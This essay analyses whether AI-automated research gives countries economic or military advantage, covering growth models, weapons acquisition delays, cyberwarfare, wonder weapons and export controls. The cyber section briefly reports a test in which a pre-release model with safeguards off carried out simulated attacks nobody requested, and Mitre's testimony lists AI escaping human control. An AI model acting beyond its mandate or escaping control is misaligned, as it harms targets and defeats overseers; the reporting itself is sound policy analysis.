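A larger correction accounts for the investment that new ideas make profitable. When a battery factory buys a newly invented coating machine, growth accounting attributes much of the resulting growth to extra capital. Without new ideas, the factory could only keep buying more of the old machines, and each would add less than the one before. In the textbook model of growth, a rise in TFP makes investment more profitable, and firms add capital until it has grown as fast as output. The full effect of 0.4 points of TFP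 growth is therefore 0.4 divided by labour's elasticity of 0.6, which is about 0.7 points, or roughly a third of the total.

An influential 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues goes further and credits research with all TFP growth. Erdil and Barnett call this assumption unsupported, but calculate that even if it were true, the elasticity for R&D would be about 0.3, roughly the same as for capital. The elasticity for labour would still be larger, but by about two to one rather than five to one.

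The ranking also compares equal percentage increases in labour and research, but AI may increase one more than the other. A company with enough chips can run more copies of an AI researcher, while an AI plumber also needs a robot. Suppose AI multiplied all research inputs by 100 but only doubled labour elsewhere. At an elasticity of 0.3, the extra research would eventually raise output about fourfold, while the extra labour would raise it by about half. Even at 0.12, the research would raise output slightly more than the labour. These calculations apply the elasticities to far larger changes than the small ones they describe, and a hundred times as many researchers would run short of laboratories long before they had this effect. But the calculations show that labour's higher elasticity doesn't by itself make broad automation the more valuable use of AI.

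Barnett has since clarified that he and Erdil accept that technological progress drives growth, but deny that explicit R&D, the work of people whose job is research, accounts for most of that progress. New technology also depends on the people who build the test facilities, make the instruments and install the finished product. If AI and robots did all of that work, Barnett would count most of the gain as broad automation, even if it produced a better battery sooner.

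How an economist classifies the gain may not matter to a country that wants the battery, but it matters a good deal for Conclusion B. If Barnett is right, a government that took control of a few data centres full of AI researchers would hold only a small part of what produces new technology. The rest would be spread across ordinary industry, which is much harder to control.

### The weak links model

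Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, doubt that automation of any kind will speed up growth quickly. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they estimate that output in 2040 will be only 4% higher than if growth had not accelerated. That 4% would come on top of normal growth. At 1.4% a year, the starting rate in the paper's January version, income per person would rise by about a third in 20 years.

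The low figure follows from "weak links". An economy needs many different tasks, and doing more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had gone brittle in the cold, a failure that better engines would not have prevented. Weak links limit the whole economy much as the slow stage limits a battery project, except that tasks in the economy can partly substitute for one another.

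Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a share *s* of the economy, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, then:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of the American economy. Cognitive work, meaning any work a person could do remotely on a computer, is about a third, on the rough assumption that it earns half of all pay.

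| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The size of the gain therefore depends on σ. Free and unlimited thinking would make the country 50% richer if σ is 0.5, the value Jones and Tonetti used in January, but less than 20% richer if σ is 0.3, the value they adopted in March. The gain grows without limit as σ approaches 1.

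The forecast for 2040 comes from a fuller version of the model, in which new ideas make machines more productive, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. It assumes a fixed list of tasks, each of which either a person or a machine can do. In the January version, machines improve about 5 percentage points a year faster than people. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when each became automated. By its estimates, about a third of tasks in private business were automated in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti warned that these estimates were the weakest part of the paper and would change.

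In the March version, Jones and Tonetti lowered σ, reduced the advantage of machines to 3.6 points a year, and got a gain of 3% by 2040 and 13% by 2060. They also added a second scenario, in which machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth would then approach 10% a year by 2040, and income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. By May, Jones (2026) was showing 13% growth by 2040 for that scenario in slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

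The 4% figure therefore follows if AI continues the automation of the past 70 years at about the same pace. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links. But the gap between Jones and Tonetti's two scenarios comes from how fast machines improve, since weak links are equally hard to overcome in both.

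Good historical evidence supports the slower scenario. Conversable Economist, whose author edits the journal that published Jones's article, points out that American income per person has grown at about 2% a year since 1870, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived. An ordinary desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth didn't speed up. Jones suspects that all these inventions may have been necessary just to keep growth at 2%. AI could likewise do no more than maintain that rate.

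Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that weak links have slowed growth because they needed human labour, and that they will no longer need it once robots can do general work as well as a typical person. The blogger expects such robots by about 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that might need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and looking after a confused patient at night. The blogger thinks AI will outperform people at any such task that growth requires. The blogger also notes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to record much effect from modern AI.

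The logic is sound, and Jones and Tonetti's own model produces explosive growth once machines can do everything. The date is much less certain, because it depends largely on the assumption that the rapid progress METR has measured on software tasks will carry over to physical work. Even the blogger expects energy to limit growth after 2030.

Jones and Tonetti reran the January version of their model with one change, a one-off 25% rise in research productivity, and the gain after 20 years rose from 4% to 22%. They call the 25% somewhat arbitrary, and it applies to research in every field, so METR's finding that one company had doubled its pace in one field doesn't show that AI has achieved it. But even in a model built around bottlenecks, moderately better research adds far more over 20 years than the expected acceleration in automation does. This result supports premise 2 more than anything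 else in the economic literature discussed here.

### Which work AI automated first

Erdil and Barnett expected waves of disruptive automation in ordinary jobs before AI transformed science. The official figures, which run only to 2025, don't show such a wave. Total factor productivity grew by 0.8% in 2025, slightly less than the average since 1987 and well below the 1.5% of 2024. The figures don't show a boom from faster research either, but discoveries take years to affect output, so their effect would be hard to detect this soon.

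The work inside AI companies is more informative. METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration weakens the case made by Erdil and Barnett, who argued in 2025 that AI coding tools and earlier kinds of automation had brought only marginal benefits to R&D. They also expected progress in AI to come mainly from more computing power, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

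In hindsight, AI R&D was a likely place for automation to start. AI researchers are expensive, so even a costly AI system can be worth using for some of their work. A failed experiment wastes some computing time but doesn't put a life at risk, as a failed operation can, and training a model doesn't require a professional license. AI companies also know the work well and have years of their own records to train on.

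Outside AI research, Erdil and Barnett's prediction has held up better. The list of tasks for medical scientists still looks like a fair guide to what AI can't do, and the trial with laboratory novices is consistent with that. By late 2026, AI had gone furthest in work that people do on a computer and can check easily. That work includes both research and ordinary jobs, so neither "science first" nor "ordinary jobs first" describes what happened. Programmers at a bank and at an AI laboratory use much the same tools, but an economist would count their use at the bank as broad automation and their use at the laboratory as R&D.

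### Economic value and strategic advantage

The figures so far measure economic value, but premise 2 concerns advantage. Suppose a navy buys 500 torpedoes a year at $5 million each, and researchers then find a quieter propeller that costs no more to make. The contractor still sells $2.5 billion worth of torpedoes a year. If the new model can get close to ships that would have heard the old one, the navy may win a battle it would have lost. Measured output per hour will still be the same unless statisticians adjust for the improvement.

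Even a perfect adjustment would miss most of the effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes general government, including the armed forces, from its measure of business output. The measure includes the torpedo when the contractor makes it, but not what the navy achieves with it. Civilian research has a milder form of the same problem. If AI helped cure Alzheimer's disease, people would gain years of healthy life, and Conversable Economist suggests that such benefits could matter more than anything AI adds to economic growth.

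Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI, which depend on improving nearly every link, but may speed up the harm, because breaking one link can disable the whole chain. By his estimate, infinite software would make the United States only about 2% richer, yet he warns that someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A technology with a small share of economic value can therefore have a large military effect, at least in cyberattack, where the finished weapon is itself software.

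Governments can also choose what to research. If the market decides, most AI might do ordinary work such as processing invoices, as Erdil and Barnett expect, because most wages are paid for that kind of work. But a defence ministry could reserve a small part of the country's computing power for research on codes, sensors and propellers without raising or lowering growth much.

None of this shows that research provides most of a country's advantage. Broad automation could make the country richer and help it build torpedoes in large numbers, which may matter more than quiet propellers in a long war. Spillovers are a large part of research's value to an economy, but they also benefit other countries. If a country publishes a better battery design, its lead may last only until rivals copy it. A secret propeller design might add almost nothing to growth and still give the navy an advantage for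 years.

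## From a research result to a weapon

A design for a quieter torpedo propeller gives a navy no advantage by itself. The navy also needs a working torpedo that uses it, several hundred copies of that torpedo, crews who can operate them and officers who have decided how to use them. The military half of premise 3, that the research capacity behind new industries also yields new weapons, depends on how long these steps take and how much of the work AI can speed up.

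### The steps after design

AI-automated research helps most with design. Once it has found a promising propeller shape for a torpedo, the torpedo may also need a different motor or casing. AI can do much of that design work too, since it is largely calculation and drawing.

Engineers then have to test the design outside a computer. They make a few propellers, run them in a tank and eventually fire test torpedoes at sea. AI can reduce the number of trials by choosing them well, but each sea trial still needs a ship, a crew and decent weather. If the torpedo works, a factory has to make it in quantity, which takes machine tools, suppliers and skilled workers.

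Crews must also learn to use the weapon, and the navy may have to change its doctrine, its settled ideas about how to fight. If enemy ships hear the torpedo later than before, captains might fire from different positions, and they will want to try this in exercises before they risk a submarine on it. Burdette (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommends that American forces look for uses of AI that draw on mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command (letting junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders). A service could buy excellent AI and still be bad at mission command, because that depends on how much senior officers trust their juniors.

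| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Searching, simulating, drawing | Agreeing on what the weapon is for |
| Testing | Choosing trials, analysing results | Building prototypes and running sea trials |
| Production | Planning the factory, spotting faults | Tools, materials, suppliers, skilled workers |
| Training | Simulators, practice opponents | The crews' own learning |
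| Doctrine | Playing out imaginary battles | Exercises, and persuading officers |

### Two clocks that fall out of step

The most detailed military case for the research channel cites these delays as evidence, although they look like a straightforward objection to it. The case comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) describe defence planning as an attempt to keep two clocks in step. One marks the pace at which a country develops its own defences, and the other marks the pace of science and technology, and so what an enemy might be able to build.

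The American navy formally began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even a modest change to a nuclear warhead typically takes a decade. Planners can accept such long timescales if they can guess roughly what science will make possible while the submarine is in service. AI could make science advance much faster without speeding up the building or modification of weapons. A rival might then find a way to defeat the submarine faster than the navy could modify it.

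However, the rival also faces delays. If the discovery only works with a new network of sensors across an ocean, the rival has to design, buy and install the network, which may give the navy advance warning. A better way to analyse recordings from the rival's existing sensors might be in use within months. The argument is therefore strongest for discoveries that work on existing equipment.

Generous and colleagues also explain why AI might make discoveries that people miss, citing a study by Sourati and Evans of how scientists' contacts affect their discoveries. Some important new materials required ideas from researchers who were several acquaintances apart, and that distance slowed the discovery by more than 50% on average, and by more than a decade in some cases. An AI system that has read all of those researchers' work doesn't depend on their contacts to combine the ideas.

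As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. They say a country would keep such a breakthrough secret, which is true but makes their warning hard to test. They call it a "reasonable guess" that adversaries are using, or soon will use, AI agents to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week. They offer no evidence for this, and the figure only makes sense if "breakthroughs" means potential breakthroughs. They also have a stake in the question, because they want the government to build an "AI Factory for Defense Science" for laboratories like theirs.

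### What an attempt costs

The best part of the Los Alamos paper is its account of problems that are hard to solve but whose answers are easy to check. Code-breaking is the clearest case. Many codes are secure only because nobody knows a fast way to factorise very large numbers, which means finding the smaller numbers that multiply to make them. Finding two numbers that multiply to 62,773,913 would take most people a long afternoon, but anyone can check in a minute that 7,919 and 7,927 do.

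Generous and colleagues imagine half a dozen mathematicians from different fields working on a better method of factorising. Each costs $20,000 a month, and a very efficient team might produce one promising idea a year. The team would cost $1.44 million a year, which they round down to perhaps a million dollars for one long shot. They say an AI system could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

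If "a few hundred" means $300, each machine attempt costs 30 cents. The machine is the better buy whenever

machine's chance of success / team's chance of success > $0.30 / $1,000,000

which is about one in 3.3 million. If the mathematicians' idea had a 1% chance of working, a machine attempt would be worth its 30 cents even with a chance of one in 330 million. The paper compares this to strip-mining. A government no longer needs to know where the gold is if it can afford to dig up the whole hillside. On this view, strategic advantage may come to depend less on brilliant people and more on computing power and cheap electricity.

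The ratio changes quickly when checking costs money, because every attempt needs a check whether a person or a machine made it.

| Extra cost of checking one attempt | Human attempt in total | Machine attempt in total | Success rate the machine needs, compared with the team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | $0.30 | one 3.3-millionth |
| $100 | $1,000,100 | $100.30 | about one ten-thousandth |
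| $10,000 | $1,010,000 | $10,000.30 | about one hundredth |
| $1 million | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000.30 | about half |

If checking an idea requires a million-dollar sea trial, the AI's ideas have to be at least half as good as the experts'. In that case the test range is the scarce resource, and even a country with unlimited computing power would have to wait to use it.

Designs for shaped charges (explosives that concentrate their force in one direction) and new ways to identify undersea vehicles seem harder to check by computer than code-breaking, though Generous and colleagues put all three in the same class. A computer can check a shaped-charge design only as accurately as its simulation matches a real explosion. A method for identifying submarines needs recordings of real submarines, preferably the enemy's, which the enemy has strong reason to withhold.

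Even for code-breaking, the comparison is imperfect. A promising idea from six experts is worth more than a random algorithm, and the paper gives no source for its price of a few hundred dollars. A million attempts by one model may also amount to a few hundred ideas with small variations. Nobody knows whether ordinary computers can factorise large numbers quickly, and if they can't, the chance of success is zero however much is spent. Still, the argument looks stronger now than when it was published, because OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts show AI making attempts of this kind in bulk.

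### Proteins, weather and materials

Generous and colleagues ask what an analyst in 2010 or 2015 would have predicted for three scientific problems, to show how badly planners might misjudge the second clock.

The first is predicting a protein's shape. In a regular competition, accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016, about 0.8 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system, which predicts structures nearly as well as a laboratory can measure them. This straight-line forecast is crude, but even an analyst who had expected progress to double in speed would have been wrong by decades. The result is unusually trustworthy because the competition uses structures that laboratories have not yet published, so entrants can't look up the answers.

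But AlphaFold needed more than 100,000 known structures to learn from, and laboratories had spent about half a century measuring them. Many military problems have no such collection. The same difficulty affects the second example, an AI weather model called FourCastNet that ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation. That speedup equals about 15.5 doublings, so if computers double in speed every 18 months, hardware alone would have needed about 23 years, until 2045, to match it.

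The calculation is correct, but it leaves out better conventional software and counts the time to run FourCastNet, not to train it. More importantly, FourCastNet learned from decades of past weather, which conventional physics models had helped to reconstruct. Generous and colleagues treat weather as representative of the simulations behind modern weapons, including nuclear ones. But new weather can be observed every day, while a model of nuclear explosions would have no data from US nuclear tests after 1992, when the last one took place.

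New materials are the weakest example. Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that AI had predicted nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds, based on calculations of their energy. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year, so the same number would have taken them 160 years. At the time of publication, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

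Two chemists, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds. They also objected to calling the compounds materials, since a material is supposed to have a use. The predictions still have value, because a good list of candidates can save a chemist a lot of time. But the military uses named in the paper are tank armour, stealth and hypersonic missiles. For those, someone has to make the compound, show that it has the right properties and then manufacture it by the tonne, and the 160 years measure only progress on the list of candidates.

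### Cyber operations

Software is the main exception, because the research result is nearly the weapon. Someone who finds a serious flaw in a widely used program has done the hardest part. The weapon is another program, which the attacker can test on a copy of the target's software, duplicate for free and deliver over the internet. It needs no factory and very little training. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, asks what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the best 1% of people.

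AI models are already well on their way to carrying out whole cyberattacks by themselves. The AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the British government, reported in 2026 that models were completing longer cyber tasks without help and improving faster than the earlier trend had suggested. In September it reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, had completed simulated attacks that nobody had asked for. A real network may have defenders who notice and remove an intruder. But two years earlier, a model that could carry out a whole attack by itself would have been remarkable even in a simulation.

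Turning an attack into a victory is harder than carrying one out. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) accepts that advanced AI would most plausibly outperform people in cyber operations, but notes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use whatever it had. He also argues that AI would have no reliable way into air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks.

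Attackers can cross an air gap, but not reliably. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried the worm in on a USB stick. That attack took years of preparation and set back one plant.

Defenders can also use AI to find and repair the same software flaws. Whether attackers or defenders gain more will depend partly on how often organisations such as hospitals and power companies install updates. Research turns into weapons fastest in cyberwarfare, but those weapons also lose their value fastest. A flaw may stop working as soon as the victim understands what happened, so an attacker can't rely on a stockpile of flaws as a navy relies on its torpedoes.

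### Why weapons take so long

Major programmes for physical weapons now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress and publishes the assessment each year, expects the average to rise. The present figure understates the time needed because several programmes are delaying important milestones or have yet to set new delivery dates.

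Suppose that design takes three of the 12 years and that AI does all of it instantly. The weapon then arrives after nine years, a speed-up of a third. Design could well take more or less time than that, but by Amdahl's law the stages that AI doesn't accelerate still limit a navy's overall speed-up, as they do a battery laboratory's.

The Pentagon has a faster route for some programmes that should take five years. Of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies, which still needed development before anyone could rely on them. GAO looked at eight such programmes that are still on the route, and seven still have immature technologies. Faster research might help, since a research system could improve ideas that have only worked in a laboratory. It could also make the problem worse by giving programme managers more new ideas to adopt before they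 are mature. GAO recommends that programmes begin with mature technologies, or develop the immature ones separately.

The process need not take twelve years, though. GAO blames overly rigid requirements and optimistic schedules, among other things, and recommends the approach of leading companies, which release a basic version and then keep improving it. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) describes waste in weapons buying as the loss of billions of dollars and decades of time, and gives an Army headset as an example. The Pentagon announced another reform in November 2025. It is exploring a process that could build, test and deliver connected sets of sensors and weapons within 24 months, using products already on the market. GAO found that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms.

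A country that bought weapons more sensibly might therefore gain more from AI than a country with better AI and a slower defence ministry. It would also need to prepare for testing. Engineers can run some tests on a "digital twin", a virtual copy of a weapon that receives data from the real one, and AI could run such tests around the clock. GAO found that few programmes were developing twins that fully met its standards.

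### Know-how that rivals can't copy

Money and a good design may still not be enough to build an advanced weapon. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, argue that complexity has made such weapons much harder to imitate. They compare China with an earlier rising power, Imperial Germany, which before the First World War built battleships comparable to HMS Dreadnought, the British ship that had made older battleships obsolete. A century later, China had trouble upgrading its fighter jets to rival American ones, despite globalisation and opportunities for cyber-espionage.

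They attribute this to thousands of small faults. In War on the Rocks, they give a rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of software, which means a fighter with a million lines of code has 5,900 defects, some of which may spoil a mission. Engineers learn to anticipate such faults by building aircraft and seeing what goes wrong, and a stolen blueprint doesn't contain that experience. Hardware leaves even less room for error. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they argue that a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

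An AI system is unlikely to produce a working jet from textbooks alone, because much of the knowledge is in test records and in the habits of people who have built engines before. An established manufacturer could give an AI system those records, but its rivals couldn't. In that case, AI would strengthen countries that already make good weapons, which supports premise 4, that a lead lasts long enough to matter.

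AI also weakens part of the argument. Finding software faults is now one of its main strengths, so the 5,900 defects should be a smaller obstacle than they were in 2019. The engine is still difficult because of the metals and heat involved, but this only delayed China, which was showing its J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese engines by 2021. The brothers' evidence shows that catching up was slow for people, but it is not yet known how slow it would be for a country with good AI and its own test stands.

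### Opponents who adapt

A weapon that works in trials must also work against people who are trying to defeat it. Weisiger, a political scientist, argues that war limits what even a perfect intelligence could achieve, because a good opponent avoids being predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, even the cleverest player can win only a third of the rounds on average against someone who chooses at random.

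The German conquest of France in 1940 was a gamble, although it looks brilliant in hindsight. If French and British generals had recognised the plan sooner, they might have surrounded the attacking army. An AI general might find the best available gamble and still be unable to remove the risk. Likewise, it might find the way through a well-prepared defence with the fewest casualties, but a great many people would still die.

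Opponents respond to new technology in a similar way. When drones became important in Ukraine, both sides invested in jamming equipment and hung up nets. Modern firepower destroys equipment so quickly that Weisiger expects an army using advanced AI to need constant replacements, and its factories to limit what it could do. He accepts that the gap between armies with and without AI would grow, but he expects a much smaller gain over an advanced army that lacks only the best AI.

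He is persuasive about AI as a general or a drone pilot, but he says much less about AI as a researcher. Countermeasures such as jammers and nets also have to be invented. If one side could invent the next one in a week and the other needed six months, both sides would still adapt, but the slower side would be at a disadvantage. Production would then matter a lot, which is why Aschenbrenner's forecast relies so heavily on robot factories. Without them, the faster inventor would have an excellent design but no stock to deploy.

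### The missing wonder weapon

Some writers think a single invention could make all these obstacles irrelevant. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls superintelligence a way to "fast-track all future military innovation." It divides possible superweapons into those that would let a country subdue its enemies without disturbing the nuclear balance and those that might destroy that balance by removing a rival's ability to strike back.

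Mitre lists a "wonder weapon" first among the five security problems that RAND sees in AGI. His example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't launch one in return. The second problem is a general shift in what makes a country powerful. For example, finding things could become easier than hiding them, which would make submarines more vulnerable. The third is that AI might teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons, although he notes that knowing how to build one is not the same as building it. The fourth is that an AI system might escape human control and act on its own. The fifth is instability, because countries racing for AGI could unintentionally start a war over it.

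The first two problems call for different policies. With a wonder weapon, the advantage goes to whoever gets it first. For a general shift, Mitre cites the history of military innovation, in which adopting a new technology well has mattered more than discovering it first. Who gained most would then depend on the slow steps of production, training and doctrine, and a few months' lead in research would matter little.

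In recorded remarks that accompany the testimony, Mitre says the government should be asking what the "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" are. The question is sensible, and it implies that nobody had given him a convincing answer. Weisiger observes that such a weapon is unpredictable almost by definition. That makes the idea hard to refute, but it also means planners have no steps to examine and cannot say which ones AI has completed.

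*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) sets two conditions for AI to give a country a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to improve in an extremely rapid leap, and the result would have to undermine existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. If advanced AI instead spread through the economy as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the country that developed it first would not necessarily end up with an advantage.

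The nuclear condition is very hard to meet. If a rival has 200 warheads and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 200 is about 13% (0.99^200). At 99.9% each, it rises to 82%, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one survives to hit a city. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that AI won't make such a strike reliable. The strike would be immensely complex, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

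He also points out that nobody could test the plan in the real world. In the Los Alamos paper's terms, the answer to this problem is about as hard to check as an answer can be, because the only full test is a nuclear war. An AI system could produce a great many plans for a disarming strike within hours, but a president would have no good way to tell which of them would work.

Governments might still act as though a wonder weapon were close. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that fear of a disarming strike could lead a country to attack first even if such a strike were technically infeasible. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy* that an all-out race driven by hopes of an overwhelming first-mover advantage is a serious danger to the United States. They would prefer that the country make its AI industry harder to knock out and prepare to counter any new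 weapons its rivals develop with AI.

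## Where military and economic advantage meet and where they stay apart

If testing, production and training determine which research results become weapons, a government might still be able to tell military from economic advantage by looking at what happens after research leaves the computing centre. At that point, a torpedo in a submarine is easy to tell from a battery in a delivery van. Whether the two kinds of advantage will become harder to distinguish, as Conclusion A states, therefore depends on where people draw the line, and governments have drawn it in several places.

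### Four ways to draw the line

In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that goods count as strategic only when a country could fight with them, adapt them for fighting or turn them into "war-type goods". Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, quote him as an example of the view that still underlies most export controls. This test can cover a great many goods, because a country at war can use lorries to carry shells and wheat to feed its army. During the Korean War, according to the historian Alan Dobson, the US Commerce Department in effect treated all goods as strategic and wanted a complete embargo, whatever it cost the West. The United States did impose one on China and North Korea, but it continued a small amount of trade with the Soviet Union.

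A government can instead look at who is buying. This is easier to check, since a navy is easy to identify. But a private shipyard may build both ferries and warships, and some buyers lie about their purpose. The Soviet Union, for example, ran much of its secret biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation that made vaccines.

Technical limits are easier still to apply, because an official can look them up. A rule might allow exports of machine tools only below a certain precision. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine broke such a rule by selling the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, though the Soviet navy had started making its submarines quieter before the machines arrived.

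These limits also go out of date. *Export Controls*, written when Western countries coordinated their restrictions on the Soviet bloc, criticised the American system for requiring licences for some 40% of the country's industrial exports. By then, American companies were no longer the only makers of some restricted goods, such as powerful computers.

The last test is how soon something adds to military strength. A shell does so at once, a machine tool in a year or two, and a better school system in twenty years. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) describes a similar ordering in American practice since the Export Control Act of 1949. Officials gave priority to goods with clear military uses, and put civilian goods that could strengthen a rival's industry second. More recently, the Commerce Department under both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration said its main aim was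 to keep American technology out of China's military modernisation. Chinese officials say the real aim is to hold back their economy, and the same controls could do both.

All four tests work less well for AI-automated research. A computing centre can switch between civilian and military research within a day, and its owner may serve both a carmaker and a navy. Any amount of computing power that is enough for battery research is also enough for torpedo research. If research speeds up, some civilian discoveries will also reach the armed forces sooner.

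AI does make the test of use easier to apply, though. Toshiba Machine couldn't watch what its customers made, but a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can read each question and refuse some of them. This works only while the company keeps control of the model weights. It also works less well when a question could have either a civilian or a military purpose. For example, a question about how water flows past a propeller blade could be about a ferry or a torpedo.

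### Wealth and power as joint aims

Governments have rarely treated wealth and military power as separate goals. The dominant economic ideas in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe, which later writers called mercantilism, favoured exports, colonies and stocks of gold. In *Power versus Plenty as Objectives of Foreign Policy* (1948), the economist Jacob Viner argued that practically all mercantilists valued both wealth and power for their own sake. They believed that wealth was essential to power, that power helped a country gain or keep wealth, and that the two were in harmony in the long run. Viner was challenging the view of many historians that mercantilists wanted wealth only for the power it brought. Magnusson (2015), in *The Political Economy of Mercantilism*, agrees that people at the time almost always saw the two goals as connected.

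Britain's commercial and military interests were less aligned in the short run. In the 1740s, while Britain was at war with France, English companies insured French ships against capture by the British navy. Parliament debated the practice at length and refused to ban it. Before the next war, over North America and its beaver fur, a French ambassador reportedly thought that hats were not worth so many deaths.

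Economic interests can also be mistaken for military ones. In *Arms and Autarky in Modern European History*, Moravcsik (1991) estimated that European governments obtained about 30% of their military products from foreign or joint sources, but only 3% of comparable civilian goods such as telecommunications equipment. If governments had bought at home mainly because they feared depending on foreigners, one would expect the military share to be the lower of the two. He concluded that most of the pressure to protect arms makers came from the companies and their workers.

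The pursuit of military advantage and the pursuit of economic advantage therefore merged several centuries before AI. AI would add a faster or more reliable way to turn one advantage into the other.

The political scientist Joanne Gowa explained why even trade in harmless goods can worry a government. Trade lets each country specialize in what it does best, which frees workers and money that a rival can put into its army. Trade with an ally can strengthen a friendly army instead. If Gowa is right, allies should trade more with each other. The evidence is mixed, and Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, tried to explain why earlier findings were inconsistent.

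Gowa's argument is a problem for controls that allow civilian uses of AI and block military ones. Suppose an American company lets a rival country use its AI for battery research but blocks every military question. The rival then needs fewer of its own chemists for batteries and can move some of them to torpedoes, so the AI has still helped its navy.

Japan went further than most countries in treating civilian and military technology as one. Richard Samuels (1991), in *Reinventing Security*, traces the policy to the government that took power in 1868 under the slogan "rich nation, strong army". By 1880 the armoury at Yokosuka was producing most of Japan's motors for advanced looms. After 1945 technology flowed mainly from civilian to military uses. Japanese manufacturers that made graphite fibre for tennis rackets and golf clubs gained experience they could use in military aircraft. A senior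 official in Japan's defence research institute told an interviewer that all technology is "gray" and becomes military or civilian in its application.

Japan could have built a formidable arms industry but chose not to. In 1984 a Pentagon study team judged that it equalled or led the United States in sixteen dual-use technologies, yet in the early 1990s defence made up barely half of 1% of its industrial production. Samuels compares the country's arms sales to those of its sushi shops. Japan's constitution renounced war, the government had stopped arms exports, and in the 1950s bankers had refused to finance companies that planned to devote more than 20 or 30% of their output to defence.

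### Three kinds of fusion

The Japanese case combines three things that the word "fusion" tends to blur. Military and civilian work have a *shared input* when the same capacity serves both, as the computing centre does, and a *shared product* when one invention serves both, such as a battery used in cars and torpedoes. *Conversion* happens when a country grows richer and later spends some of the money on its armed forces. It requires no technical connection, because taxes on a biscuit factory can pay for torpedoes.

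Five cases show how differently these can combine.

| Case | Shared input | Shared product | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen fixation | Yes: the same chemical plants | Yes: ammonia | Yes, through larger harvests |
| ARPANET | Yes: the same computer scientists | Yes: ways of linking computers | Yes, but for rivals too |
| Airliners and stealth aircraft | Partly: engineers, computers, wind tunnels | Very little | Yes: airliner profits pay taxes |
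| A vaccine | Yes: the same laboratories | Yes: it protects soldiers and civilians | Weak, since rivals usually benefit |
| A code-breaking method | Yes: mathematicians and computers | Very little | None, and possibly a loss |

Nitrogen fixation, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, is the case where military and economic advantage came closest to overlapping completely. In 1914 both fertiliser and explosives depended on nitrates, and Chile produced almost 80% of the world's supply. The British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, but the German company BASF had opened a plant in 1913 to make ammonia for fertiliser, and chemists could also turn ammonia into explosives. The new industry helped Germany to fight for four years. The two uses still competed, and German harvests suffered because ammonia went into shells instead of fertiliser.

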